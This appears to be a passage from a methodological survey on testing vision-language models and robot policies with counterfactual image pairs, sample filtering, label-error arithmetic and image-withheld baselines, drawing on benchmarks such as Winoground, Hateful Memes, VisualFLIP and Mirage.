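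For another of the models, HieCoAtt, the researchers also compared the two answers within each pair. HieCoAtt answered correctly for both pictures in 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer for both in 59.9%. In some of the pairs with repeated answers, the model may have used the pictures but been unable to tell them apart, because the workers chose from photographs that a neural network represented as similar, and the models took their image features from networks of the same kind.

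*Winoground* (2022) varies both images and texts, and constrains the text more tightly. Each of its 400 examples has two photographs and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, like "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog". Experts wrote the captions and searched the Getty Images library for photographs to fit them. A model that only checks whether the things in a caption appear in the photograph cannot tell the captions apart.

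The model scores all four combinations of photograph and caption. It passes if each photograph scores higher with its own caption than with the other, and each caption scores higher with its own photograph. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives the chance of passing with random scores as one in six. This is higher than the one in 16 for guessing four separate answers because the comparisons share the same four scores. To pass, the two correct combinations must have the two highest scores, and they are one of six possible pairs.

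### Swapping the picture or caption of a meme

A meme can be offensive even when its picture and caption are each harmless. The caption "love the way you smell today" is friendly over a picture of roses and mean over a picture of a skunk. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain its dataset for detecting hate speech. Replacing either the skunk picture with roses or the caption with "skunks have a very particular smell" makes the skunk meme harmless.

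The researchers hired trained annotators, who started from memes in public social media groups and put the captions over similar stock photographs. Other annotators rated whether each meme was hateful. For the hateful ones, annotators then looked for a minimal replacement picture and a minimal replacement caption that would each make the meme harmless. If no new caption could make it harmless, the picture was hateful by itself. The work took 27 minutes per meme on average and produced 10,000 memes.

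Half of the test memes are hateful, so always giving the same label scores 50%. Two image-only classifiers scored about 52% and 53%, and a text-only classifier scored 62.8%. The best model using both image and text scored 69.5%, and people scored 84.7%.

The text-only score can exceed 50% because the dataset has only three of the four combinations in a full group: the hateful meme, the one with a new picture and the one with a new caption. The fourth, roses with the remark about skunks, would also be harmless, so adding it would not balance the answers. Memes with a replaced picture make up 20% of the test set. A text-only model that labels their captions hateful, because the same captions occur in hateful memes, would be wrong about that 20% but could be right about nearly everything else. Its maximum score is therefore close to 80%, compared with 50% in the banana example.

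The new captions may also have helped the text-only model. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) points out that most of the harmless replacement captions simply describe the picture. A model could learn to label plain descriptions "harmless" without using the picture.

A recent benchmark for detecting sarcasm has a much stronger clue of this kind. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 pictures with three captions: a sarcastic one, a literal description, and a description of a different but similar-looking picture. A model given only the picture therefore cannot distinguish the sarcastic caption from the other two, but a classifier trained on the captions alone labelled 99.6% of them correctly.

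The sarcastic captions came from real social media posts, while language models wrote the other two kinds, so the wording alone can hint at the label. For instance, a placeholder for a user's name appears in 37.6% of the sarcastic captions. The models that Mukhametsharip and colleagues tested were not trained on these captions, so they could not have learned this particular difference from them. They could still react to such features, and a model trained on the data would hardly need the pictures. To remove the clue, the benchmark would have to pair the same captions with other pictures that change the correct label.

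### Removing objects from a photograph

Swapping a whole photograph changes many things at once. In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) made smaller changes with a program that erased objects and filled the gaps to match the surroundings. In one set of edits, the program erased objects irrelevant to the question, so the answer should have stayed the same. For example, removing a person should not affect the answer to a question about a surfboard's colour. In the other set, which used counting questions, the program erased one of the objects being counted, so the answer should have fallen by one.

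The program treated an object as irrelevant if neither the question nor the answer mentioned it. The researchers compiled a long list of synonyms for this, because "player", "lady" and "he" can all refer to a person. To avoid visible damage to the picture, the program erased only objects that covered less than 10% of it, and skipped those that overlapped much with something the question mentioned. The researchers also used only questions that all ten of the original respondents had answered the same way.

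Three models changed their answers after 17.9%, 7.9% and 6.5% of the edits that removed something irrelevant to the question. The most stable model was 66.0% accurate on the original photographs, while the most accurate model reached 70.3%. Three people also checked 4,960 of the edits that had made at least one model change its answer. All three agreed that the original answer was still correct for 91.3% of these edits, so faulty edits account for only a small part of the changes.

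However, an object that nobody mentions can still be evidence. After the program erased the ball from a picture of a soccer field, all three models wrongly answered "tennis". The field and the players should have been enough to identify the sport, but it would have been reasonable to use the ball too. A changed answer in this set shows that the model depended on the removed object or was sensitive to the edit, and only some of those dependences are shortcuts.

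For the least stable model, wrong answers became right in 6.9% of cases. Agarwal and colleagues emphasize these changes, but they are weaker evidence of a shortcut than the group suggests. They argue that an edit that disturbed the model at random would almost never produce the correct answer out of 3,000 possible ones. But a model that is undecided between two likely answers can switch between them after any small disturbance, including one caused by the filled-in patch.

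On the counting questions, the models failed to lower their answer by one after about 80% of the removals. This figure includes many pictures they had already miscounted. In 29% to 32% of all cases, a model counted correctly before the removal and incorrectly after it. These cases are more informative, although a model that counts unreliably will also produce some of them without using a shortcut.

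Testers need both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not, because a model that often changes its answer for no good reason will look responsive to the first kind. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared edits that change the correct answer with edits of the same size in irrelevant parts of the picture. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. GPT-5-mini did so after 81% and 40%, so much of its apparent sensitivity to the evidence may be instability.

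### Finding, editing or drawing the changed image

The ways of obtaining a changed image differ in what they keep the same. A photograph found by search has no edit artefacts, but it resembles the original only in a general way, and the lighting, background and people may all differ. Some Winoground pairs match more closely because both photographs come from one series, with the same people in a similar setting. A search can also find only what someone has photographed, which is why Goyal and colleagues had trouble with green bananas.

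An image editor can make the green banana and leave most of the picture unchanged. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), a model takes a picture, a multiple-choice question and its correct answer, picks a wrong option that a single local edit could make true, and writes the instruction for that edit. It must reject any option that would leave two plausible answers or depend on details too small to see. The editor, Qwen-Image-3.0, succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 pictures. The editing cost about 643 yuan in total, or roughly two US cents per successful picture, whereas Kaushik's workers cost nearly a dollar per revised text.

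Image editors sometimes change more than the instruction asks for. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check for this. One program finds the object to be edited and outlines it, and another compares the two pictures for differences in colour, edges and local structure. The edit passes only if the picture has changed enough inside the outline and very little outside it. The check doesn't verify that the change is the one requested, so a banana that turned blue instead of green would also pass.

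Even a well-placed edit leaves traces of the image generator, so Wang and colleagues used the generator for their factual versions too. When they started from an existing photograph, they instructed the generator to preserve the object, the property in question, the background, the lighting and the camera angle. The drawback is that the factual version is no longer a real photograph.

In *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard (2023) generated both pictures from scratch, along with a new caption. They started from captions in MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. For the caption "A small child lounges with a remote in his hand", a language model suggested replacements for each noun. A program discarded suggestions that changed the caption's meaning too much or too little, then kept the most fluent remaining caption, in which the child holds a toy.

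The image generator Stable Diffusion then drew a picture for each caption. Without further control, changing one word can also change the child's face, clothes and surroundings. Le and colleagues limited this with Prompt-to-Prompt, a technique that makes the two pictures share some of the computation that links words to parts of the image. More sharing makes the pictures more alike, but some changes, such as a different body shape, need less sharing. They therefore generated 100 pairs of pictures for each pair of captions, with varying amounts of sharing, and used CLIP to choose the best pair.

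CLIP represents every text and every image as a list of numbers, or vector. Write T and T′ for the vectors of the original and changed captions, and I and I′ for those of the two pictures. Le and colleagues chose the pair of pictures with the highest value of

(T′ − T) · (I′ − I) / (‖T′ − T‖ ‖I′ − I‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the change in the text and the change in the image, both as represented by CLIP. It is close to 1 when the pictures differ in the same way as the captions. A pair in which the child's clothes had also changed should score lower. The method carries over CLIP's mistakes, so Le and colleagues left CLIP out of their main retrieval test.

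The process produced 17,410 pairs of images. Each example has the same form as one in Winoground, with two images and two captions, and each caption matches one image. When people were asked which caption fitted an image, they chose the intended one for 79.1% of the images made from original captions and 67.3% of those made from changed captions. The second figure may be lower because the second image shares computation with the first, which can prevent the new object from appearing properly.

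These faulty pairs affected the test results. Flava, a model that matches images with text, ranked the correct caption first for 21.3% of the generated pictures, 57% lower than its score on MS-COCO's photographs. The gap was 47% when the test included only the pairs that people had matched correctly. In the reverse task of finding the picture for a caption, the gap shrank from 16% to 3%. Part of this improvement may come from the reduced set having fewer wrong options. The remaining gap reflects both the change from real to generated pictures and the difficulty of telling similar pictures apart.

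Drawing the pictures with a program gives the most control over what changes between them. Three-quarters of the 687 pairs in VisualFLIP were made this way. Each program starts from a written description of a scene's objects, positions, labels and values. It changes one item, draws both versions and calculates both answers. The rest of the picture changes only where that item affects it, and neither picture carries traces of editing. For the other 172 pairs, Zhu and colleagues used an image generator to edit existing pictures of mathematical puzzles, for example by changing a weight from 8 kg to 4 kg.

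The best models of 2026 do fairly well on these pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash got both pictures right in 81.2% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 57.2%, and the older GPT-4o in 23.3%. A model can respond to the change and still score low. Kimi K2.6 got both right in only 41.6% of pairs, but among the pairs where it got at least one right, it gave the same answer to both pictures only 2.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o. Most of Kimi's errors were therefore new wrong answers, not repeats of its answer to the other picture, which suggests that it responded to the change but could not solve the puzzle.

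However, drawing by program works best for diagrams and puzzles, where a model can seldom guess the answer from general knowledge, such as where a laser beam in an unfamiliar diagram will end. Such pairs are therefore a good way to test whether a model responds to a change in the picture, but they reveal little about whether it would follow prior knowledge over the picture and call a green banana yellow.

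### When the picture overrides the words

The visual question-answering models trained on the original VQA data relied too much on the words, whereas robot models can rely too much on the images. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. The training demonstrations often show only one or a few tasks in a given scene, so the scene alone can be enough to predict what to do.

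In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three such models in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. They kept the scene layouts and wrote instructions for 50 other tasks the robot could do there. Some tasks were to pick up an object that had only been part of the background during training, and others involved objects the researchers had added. For each attempt, they recorded whether the robot completed the instructed task and whether it completed the original training task instead. They also ran the original tasks with and without an instruction. The table shows how often each model completed the task, in per cent.

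| Model | Original task, with its instruction | Original task, no instruction | New instruction: does the instructed task | New instruction: does the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 0.4% of the time. This alone would not show a shortcut, because the model had not practiced the new tasks and might have lacked the skill. Stronger evidence is that the robot competently performed a task nobody had asked for in 78.6% of attempts, much as a VLM shown a green banana gives the prior answer, "yellow". It touched the object named in the instruction in only 4.7% of attempts.

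Fang and colleagues also removed the object of the original task from some of the scenes and gave the same new instructions. Average success across the three models rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The robots therefore had some of the necessary skill, but the familiar object had been distracting them from the instructed one. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in only 14.4% of these attempts, so distraction doesn't fully explain its failures.

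The same thing happened with a real robot arm. The researchers put three identical white cups in a row and trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with the middle cup and one each with the left and right cups. When they asked for the left or right cup, the robot touched the correct one in only 20% and 30% of trials, respectively. Because the cups were identical, an inability to recognise or grip them cannot easily explain the failures.

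One group of the original LIBERO tasks uses the same scene throughout, so the robot's task depends mainly on the instruction. The three models completed between 95.8% and 98.0% of these tasks with an instruction, but only between 3.4% and 10.2% without one. The models can thus use the words when their training has paired one scene with several instructions.

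## Removing invalid and ambiguous samples

Some counterfactual samples are useless for testing because they lack the intended change. An image generator may draw four legs when the instruction calls for five, and a worker asked to find a photograph that changes the answer to a question may pick one where the original answer still holds. Researchers try to find such samples before scoring any model, because they can lower the score of a model that answers correctly or raise the score of one that takes a shortcut.

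### What makes a changed sample valid

A sample is invalid if its edit was supposed to change the correct answer but did not. AutoCAD, an automatic text editor built by Wen and colleagues, produced such a sample from a sentence predicting that "pretentious types" would "suck up to" a film project. It replaced "suck up" with "adore" and labelled the result positive, but the new sentence still mocks the people who like the film. The same problem can arise when images are edited to contradict a known fact, for example by making a film poster credit an actor who was not in the film. *WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rejects such an edit if the new detail could be another valid version of the same thing. Repainting a car, for instance, contradicts nothing if the manufacturer sold it in both colours.

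Anything the question assumes must still be true of the changed version, or the question won't make sense. For example, an edit that removes the banana leaves "What colour is the banana?" without an answer. Goyal and colleagues tested their workers to make sure they understood this rule.

Each sample must have only one defensible answer. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks was to name the direction an object faces. They rejected pictures such as a person in three-quarter view looking at the camera, because both "front" and one of the sides would be reasonable answers.

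The edit must leave everything else that matters to the test unchanged. Wang and colleagues also gave traffic signs unusual shapes, such as a diamond for a stop sign, and told the image generator to keep the text, colours and markings. If the word "stop" had disappeared along with the octagon, the picture would no longer suggest "octagon", the answer expected from prior knowledge, and a model could answer "diamond" without resisting that expectation.

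The evidence for the correct answer must be visible in the image. A generator may add a fifth leg to a dog but draw it so close to another leg that nobody can tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues rejected such pictures, as well as those in which the object in question was hidden or cut off. They also rejected pictures with visible editing boundaries or breaks in texture, which would not make the answer wrong but could give a model something else to react to.

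### Answering without knowing the intended answer

The simplest way to check a sample is to have someone answer the question, but what that person already knows can affect the answer. An annotator who has just read that the horse in an image should have five legs may mistake a shadow for the fifth.

Wang and colleagues therefore hid the intended answers from their two annotators. Each annotator independently answered the same multiple-choice question that the models would get. The researchers kept an image only if both annotators chose the intended answer and found the quality acceptable, and they did not seek a third opinion to settle disagreements. They kept 510 of 936 candidates. The share kept was 90.2% for shape, 88.9% for colour, 50.6% for direction, 38.5% for the relative position of two objects, and 36.4% for counting legs.

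Wang and colleagues point out that these differences are consistent with image generators tending to produce familiar forms. But the rejected images include ambiguous and blurred ones, so the rates do not measure how often the generator failed to follow the instructions.

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, applied a different rule to 452 photographs from which they had removed one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar. Three annotators saw the edited and original photographs in shuffled order, without knowing which were which. They judged whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible, and rated signs of editing from 1 to 5. A photograph went back for re-editing if at least two annotators agreed on any of three problems: they still saw the part in the edited version, they rated the signs of editing 4 or higher, or they could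 not find the part in the original. The last problem would point to a fault in the photograph or the question rather than in the edit. Under this rule, 21 of the 452 photographs went back for re-editing.

The approval rule affects how many good images a tester loses. Suppose each annotator independently has a 10% chance of misjudging any image. If two annotators must both approve an image, as in the first procedure, they will reject 19% of the good images and accept 1% of the bad ones. If two out of three must approve, as in the second, both figures are 2.8%. The strict rule may therefore explain part of the high rejection rate in Wang and colleagues' data.

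Some checks are not blind, so annotators know what was edited. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) erased objects from scenes and showed annotators the two versions side by side, with a red mask over the object in the original. Annotators were asked only whether the object was gone. If either of two annotators said no, the researchers looked again and discarded the image if the removal had failed. The mask helps annotators find the right spot quickly, but this question would not catch an edit that also changed something elsewhere in the scene.

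*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes a check in which annotators judge separately whether the picture supports the answer and whether anyone would need the picture to give it. Annotators could also choose "unsure", and a third person settled disagreements. Without the "unsure" option, annotators have to guess when a picture is ambiguous. If two people each guess at random between two answers, both will pick the intended one a quarter of the time, and the ambiguous picture will look clear.

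### Comparing discard rates

Kaushik and colleagues read the revised film reviews and rejected about 2% of them. For 60 of the 2,500 original reviews, they approved neither of the two revisions. For the inference data, three workers checked each label. Kaushik and colleagues accepted unanimous judgments and decided the other cases themselves. They discarded about 9% of the data.

Kaushik and colleagues kept an original inference pair only if all four of its revisions were valid, so the higher discard rate does not mean that workers failed four or five times as often on inference as on reviews. If every discarded group of four contained just one bad revision, the failure rate per revision was a little over 2%, about the same as for the reviews.

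VQA v2 lost potential samples before they were made, because Goyal and colleagues' workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, or about 135,000. Some of these questions had very regular answers, such as the colour of bananas, and many others were about a small object. The 24 similar photographs matched the original as a whole but often did not contain the object, so the question made no sense for them. The researchers thought that a longer list of photographs would help but would not solve the problem, since the collection might not have any picture for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes".

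A tester can also correct a sample instead of discarding it. *MindEdit-Bench* (2026) contains spatial questions about ordinary photographs, including some about hypothetical changes to the objects. Annotators reviewed 1,172 candidate questions at least twice. They accepted 758 unchanged, rejected 169, and corrected the answers to the other 245. The original answers were wrong for 24% of the questions that were kept, so a model that answered them all correctly would have scored only 76% without the corrections.

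*LIVE* (2026) tests whether VLMs report things that would be plausible in a picture but are absent from it. A language model proposed these things, and four annotators with a background in computer vision rejected or revised 4.2% of the proposals, for example because the thing was visible after all. The rate may be low because naming an absent object is easier than drawing a new one.

| Dataset | Unit | Who checked it | Share lost |
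|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues, reviews | one revised review | the researchers | about 2% |
| *LIVE* | one absent item | four experts | 4.2%, including revised items |
| Kaushik and colleagues, inference | a group of four revised pairs | three workers, then the researchers | about 9% |
| *MindEdit-Bench* | one question | annotators, in at least two rounds | 14.4%, with another 20.9% corrected |
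| Goyal and colleagues | one question with 24 photographs | workers | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | one edited image | two blind annotators | 45.5% |

A low rate can mean that the samples were good or that the check was lenient, and the table alone cannot separate the two.

### Filtering with a model

Checking by hand is slow, so some researchers use a model instead. AutoCAD keeps a rewritten example if a classifier predicts the label the rewrite was meant to produce. In Wen and colleagues' experiments on inference, the classifier predicted that label for 68.6% of the rewrites, so this filter would remove almost a third of them.

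The classifier used for filtering also selects which words to replace, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that its training exposed it to the dataset's spurious features. If it relies on a shortcut, the filter will remove the samples that would reveal that shortcut.

Suppose an editor turns 100 negative reviews of horror films into positive ones, and in ten of them also changes "horror" to "romance". A classifier that relies on genre will label the ten romance reviews positive and the other 90 negative. Filtering with this classifier discards 90 valid edits and keeps the ten in which the genre also changed. It then scores 100% on those ten, as it would on any set it had filtered, because the filter removes every sample the classifier gets wrong. Another model with the same shortcut would do about as well.

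Wen and colleagues made their data for training, and it improved accuracy on other datasets, so their classifier cannot have relied on shortcuts alone. The circularity does more harm in a test set, where the samples the classifier gets wrong are the most informative.

*Truth or Twist?* compares 15 models with 90 people as judges of whether a rewrite had changed the label. Models unrelated to the editor and not trained on the dataset came closest to the people's verdicts. They gave the best estimate 2.17 times as often as the worst. For classifiers trained on the dataset, the ratio was 0.54, although they were among the most accurate on ordinary examples. Training on the dataset may have taught these classifiers its shortcuts, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

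Even the best judge's estimate of the share of changed labels differed from the human annotators' by an average of 22.78 percentage points. In one case, Llama 3 70B judged that 85.6% of its own rewrites of film-review sentences had changed sentiment, while the annotators put the share at 42.2%. The human figures are not fully reliable either. They are based on 45 rewrites for each editor and dataset, and the annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The annotators also accepted every inference rewrite, possibly because conspicuous new words misled them.

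A VLM used to filter images can have the same bias that the test is meant to detect. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) examines whether image generators can draw scenes that follow an altered law of nature. In preliminary trials, Qwen3-VL gave high scores to some pictures that looked entirely ordinary, and the researchers had to instruct it to look for flaws. If such a model checked images meant to show green bananas, it might approve one that showed a yellow banana. A VLM being tested on that image would then be marked wrong for correctly answering "yellow", and its answer would look like reliance on prior knowledge.

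Chen and colleagues used both models and human reviewers to check the edits. If a model filters the samples first, reviewers can catch the bad ones it accepts but never see the good ones it rejects. Estimating how many good samples are lost would require reviewing a random sample of the rejects.

### How much label errors change a score

Filtering always misses some invalid or ambiguous samples, and their effect on the scores depends on where the labels come from. In VQA v2, the labels are the answers that workers gave for the new photographs. For about 9% of the questions, the new answer was the same as the old one, because the person who picked the photograph had made a mistake or because people disagreed about it. These samples are labeled correctly, but they can't test whether a model changes its answer when the photograph changes. In many other datasets, the label is the answer that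 the editor was supposed to produce, so the label is wrong if the edit fails.

We can compare a model that always gives the old answer with one that is always right on 100 changed images, including nine for which the old answer is still correct.

| Label on the nine images | Model that always gives the old answer | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer (correct) | 9% | 100% |
| New answer (wrong) | 0% | 91% |

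A model that uses the shortcut scores nine points too high when the labels are correct. If the labels are wrong, a perfect model loses nine points, and each of its apparent mistakes is the prior answer, as if it had ignored the picture. Wrong labels are worse for a test because they create evidence of a shortcut where there is none. The problem with correct labels is also easy to fix, since a changed image that keeps the old answer can serve as a factual version.

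Ambiguous samples have a milder effect. If both the old and the new answer are defensible for nine of the images and a good model picks each equally often, it will lose 4.5 points on average.

The same arithmetic helps to judge a measured drop in accuracy. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on correctly labelled samples and *e* the share of wrong labels. With two possible answers, a wrong label turns a right answer into an error and an error into a right answer, so the measured accuracy is *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. BERT scored 87.4% on Kaushik and colleagues' original reviews and 82.2% on the revised ones. Wrong labels on 7% of the revised reviews would explain the whole difference without any shortcut. For the simple word-based classifier, which fell from 80.0% to 51.0%, 48% of the labels would have to be wrong. An error rate of a few per cent is credible, but 48% is not, because the researchers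 had read every revision.

### What filtering does to the sample

Filtering keeps the samples that were easy to edit or find. In Wang and colleagues' data, colour and shape made up 29% of the candidates but 47% of the images that passed, while leg counting fell from 32% to 22%. A model that was right on 90% of the colour and shape images and 50% of all the others would average 61% on the candidates' mix of tasks and 69% on the mix that passed, so filtering alone would raise its score by more than seven points. Wang and colleagues also report separate scores for each task, which avoid this problem.

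The selection also occurs within a task, where separate scores do not help. If an image generator can rarely draw a certain animal with an extra leg, it has probably seen very few such pictures. A VLM with similar training data may have an equally strong expectation about that animal, so the missing images could be the ones where it would most often give the prior answer. The finished test would then make the shortcut look rarer than it is. VQA v2 clearly has a gap of this kind, because its workers had trouble replacing answers that rarely vary. It also has too few questions about small objects, but it is harder to say whether that gap raises or lowers scores.

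Regenerating failed samples loses fewer of them than discarding them does. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier datasets for including ambiguous images. For *CounterCount*, they generated pictures of familiar things with an unusual number of parts, such as a giraffe with five heads, and regenerated any pair that failed a manual check until it passed. This meant they did not have to drop difficult subjects. Repeated attempts still favour whatever the generator draws easily, such as a simple pose against a plain background, so it is useful to report the number of attempts per accepted image.

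It is better to filter out doubtful images strictly and report what was removed. If they stay in the test set, nobody can tell whether a wrong answer comes from the model or the image.

### What to report

Readers need the rejection rate for each type of edit, preferably with the reasons. In Wang and colleagues' data, the overall acceptance rate of 54.5% would not have shown on its own that colour edits nearly always worked and leg edits mostly failed. The reasons matter because a missing edit, an ambiguous image and a blurred image distort a test in different ways.

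Agreement between annotators is hard to interpret when nearly all their answers are the same. On the edited photographs of Luo and colleagues, 97.6% of all answers were "not visible", and any two annotators agreed about 95% of the time. But two people who gave that answer at random 97.6% of the time would also agree on about 95% of the photographs. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would therefore be close to zero. Luo and colleagues instead report a value of 0.95 for Gwet's AC1, a measure better suited to such one-sided answers.

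Both measures are also limited because the re-editing rule guarantees that at least two of the three annotators answered correctly for every released photograph, which made high agreement on the finished set inevitable. Agreement on the first round of edits, before any repairs, would better show how clear the edits were. The ratings for signs of editing averaged 2.8 for the edited photographs and 1.4 for the originals, so people could often see traces of the edit even in photographs that had passed.

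Measuring the error that remains after filtering requires a fresh check of samples that have already passed. *RePair* (2026) includes such a check for edited pairs meant to train models that match pictures with captions. People re-examined 800 pairs that had survived the automatic selection and found that the edit had stayed minimal in 93.3% of them. Among pairs with an edited image, the two versions formed a valid contrast in 92.0% of cases on one dataset and 87.0% on the other. Each group had 200 pairs, so the 87.0% figure is uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction. A check of this size can reveal a serious problem in a dataset, but ruling out a low error rate is harder. Even if a tester re-examines 300 randomly chosen samples and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

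## Testing the model with one input withheld

A blind baseline is the score a model gets when a tester withholds one of its inputs, usually the image. Researchers measure it either by training a new model on the remaining input, as with the hypothesis-only classifiers, or by asking an existing VLM the usual questions without the images.

A blind test complements a test with edited pairs. If a VLM answers "yellow" when asked the color of a banana it cannot see, "yellow" is its prior answer, and the tester knows which error to look for when the banana is green. A blind test also catches questions that give away their own answers, a flaw that even a perfect edit cannot prevent. For *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of impossible scenes and had to discard or rewrite questions such as "What color is the green tiger in the image?"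 A model could answer this correctly without using the picture, and so appear not to rely on its knowledge that tigers are orange.

A high blind score shows that the questions can be answered without the image, but the model may still use the image when it has one. Comparing its answers with and without the image doesn't show whether it does, because a model asked the color of a yellow banana will give the same answer both times even if it uses the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats such a comparison only as a proxy for image use.

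In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used edits to separate the two possibilities. On SNLI, a RoBERTa model trained on hypotheses alone had an accuracy of 70%, compared with 91% for one trained on both premises and hypotheses. The researchers took examples that simple models, including the hypothesis-only one, had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises so that a different label became correct. The model trained on both sentences was right on about 73% of the 300 rewritten pairs, so it mostly used the premise even for examples whose original label could be predicted without it. But its accuracy was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, and BERT had also done poorly on the premises that Kaushik's workers revised.

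### Accuracy without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) first asked models 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked for a licence plate number, Gemini-3-Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that it was a Texas plate. The researchers call these invented pictures mirages. When they added a common benchmark instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

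They then ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks cover academic subjects and videos, and three cover medicine and microscopy. The prompts were identical in both conditions, so they still told the model to answer from an image, and on most of the benchmarks to select exactly one option. The researchers define the mirage score as

accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

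On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

This ratio can be high even if a model only guesses when the images are withheld. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes/no questions, so a model that scored 70% with images and guessed without them would have a mirage score of 71%. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, a ratio of 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores leaves 51 points with images and 23 without, a ratio of 45%. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

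Asadi and colleagues also write that every model's score without images was higher than its gain from adding them. Their counts contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it answered 32.1% of the questions correctly without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

The researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, to see how much it could learn from the questions alone. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model never saw the X-rays, the questions and answer options must contain strong clues. The result doesn't show that the frontier models used the same clues, because the small model had trained on the benchmark's own questions.

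### Omitting the image or asking for a guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, some benchmark designers tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and unchanged in two.

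The researchers suggest that when a model is asked to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question explicitly states, but if it isn't told that the image is missing, it invents a picture to fit a likely answer and may draw on patterns learned from similar questions. Consistent with this, Gemini-3-Pro did better without images when the prompt named the benchmark. But the researchers acknowledge that they inferred this explanation and did not examine the model's internal workings. The model was also asked to give a reason when it guessed, which could have affected the answers. Whatever the cause, a tester who asks for guesses may underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

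The way the picture is withheld also affects the score. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on a task with possessive words was 70.3% with no image, 63.3% with an empty image and 26.6% with an unrelated image. Llama-4-Scout's accuracy rose across the same conditions, from 39.1% to 42.2% to 48.4%.

Refusals also make a model's score without images harder to interpret. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, counted GPT-4o's refusals as wrong answers when they tested it without images. This is a reasonable way to score the model, but a refusal doesn't show that the question needs its image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that reduced the share of ungrounded answers to blank or mismatched images from 45–88% to 3–18%, though the models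 then also declined some questions with valid images. A model trained this way would score low without images even on questions whose text gives away the answer.

### Removing questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a way to compare a set of models. They run every model on the benchmark without images, remove each question that at least one model answers correctly, and then test the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. An optional step also removes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer. Without that step, B-Clean removed about three-quarters of each of three benchmarks. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the questions were removed.

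| Benchmark | Model | All questions, no images | All questions, with images | Remaining questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
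| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |

Many of the removed questions may well need their images. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right on about 1 − (3/4)³ = 58% of the questions. B-Clean would therefore remove more than half of a four-option benchmark even if every question needed its image.

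The procedure also keeps only questions for which every model's blind answer was wrong. The remaining questions therefore resemble counterfactual images, since a model that repeats its blind answer will always be wrong. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the MicroVQA questions that remained, although guessing among at most five options would give at least 20% on average. Wrong labels are another possible cause, because a question with a wrong label is likely to survive the filter. If 3% of MicroVQA's 1,042 labels were wrong and all of those questions survived, they would make up 13% of the remaining 240.

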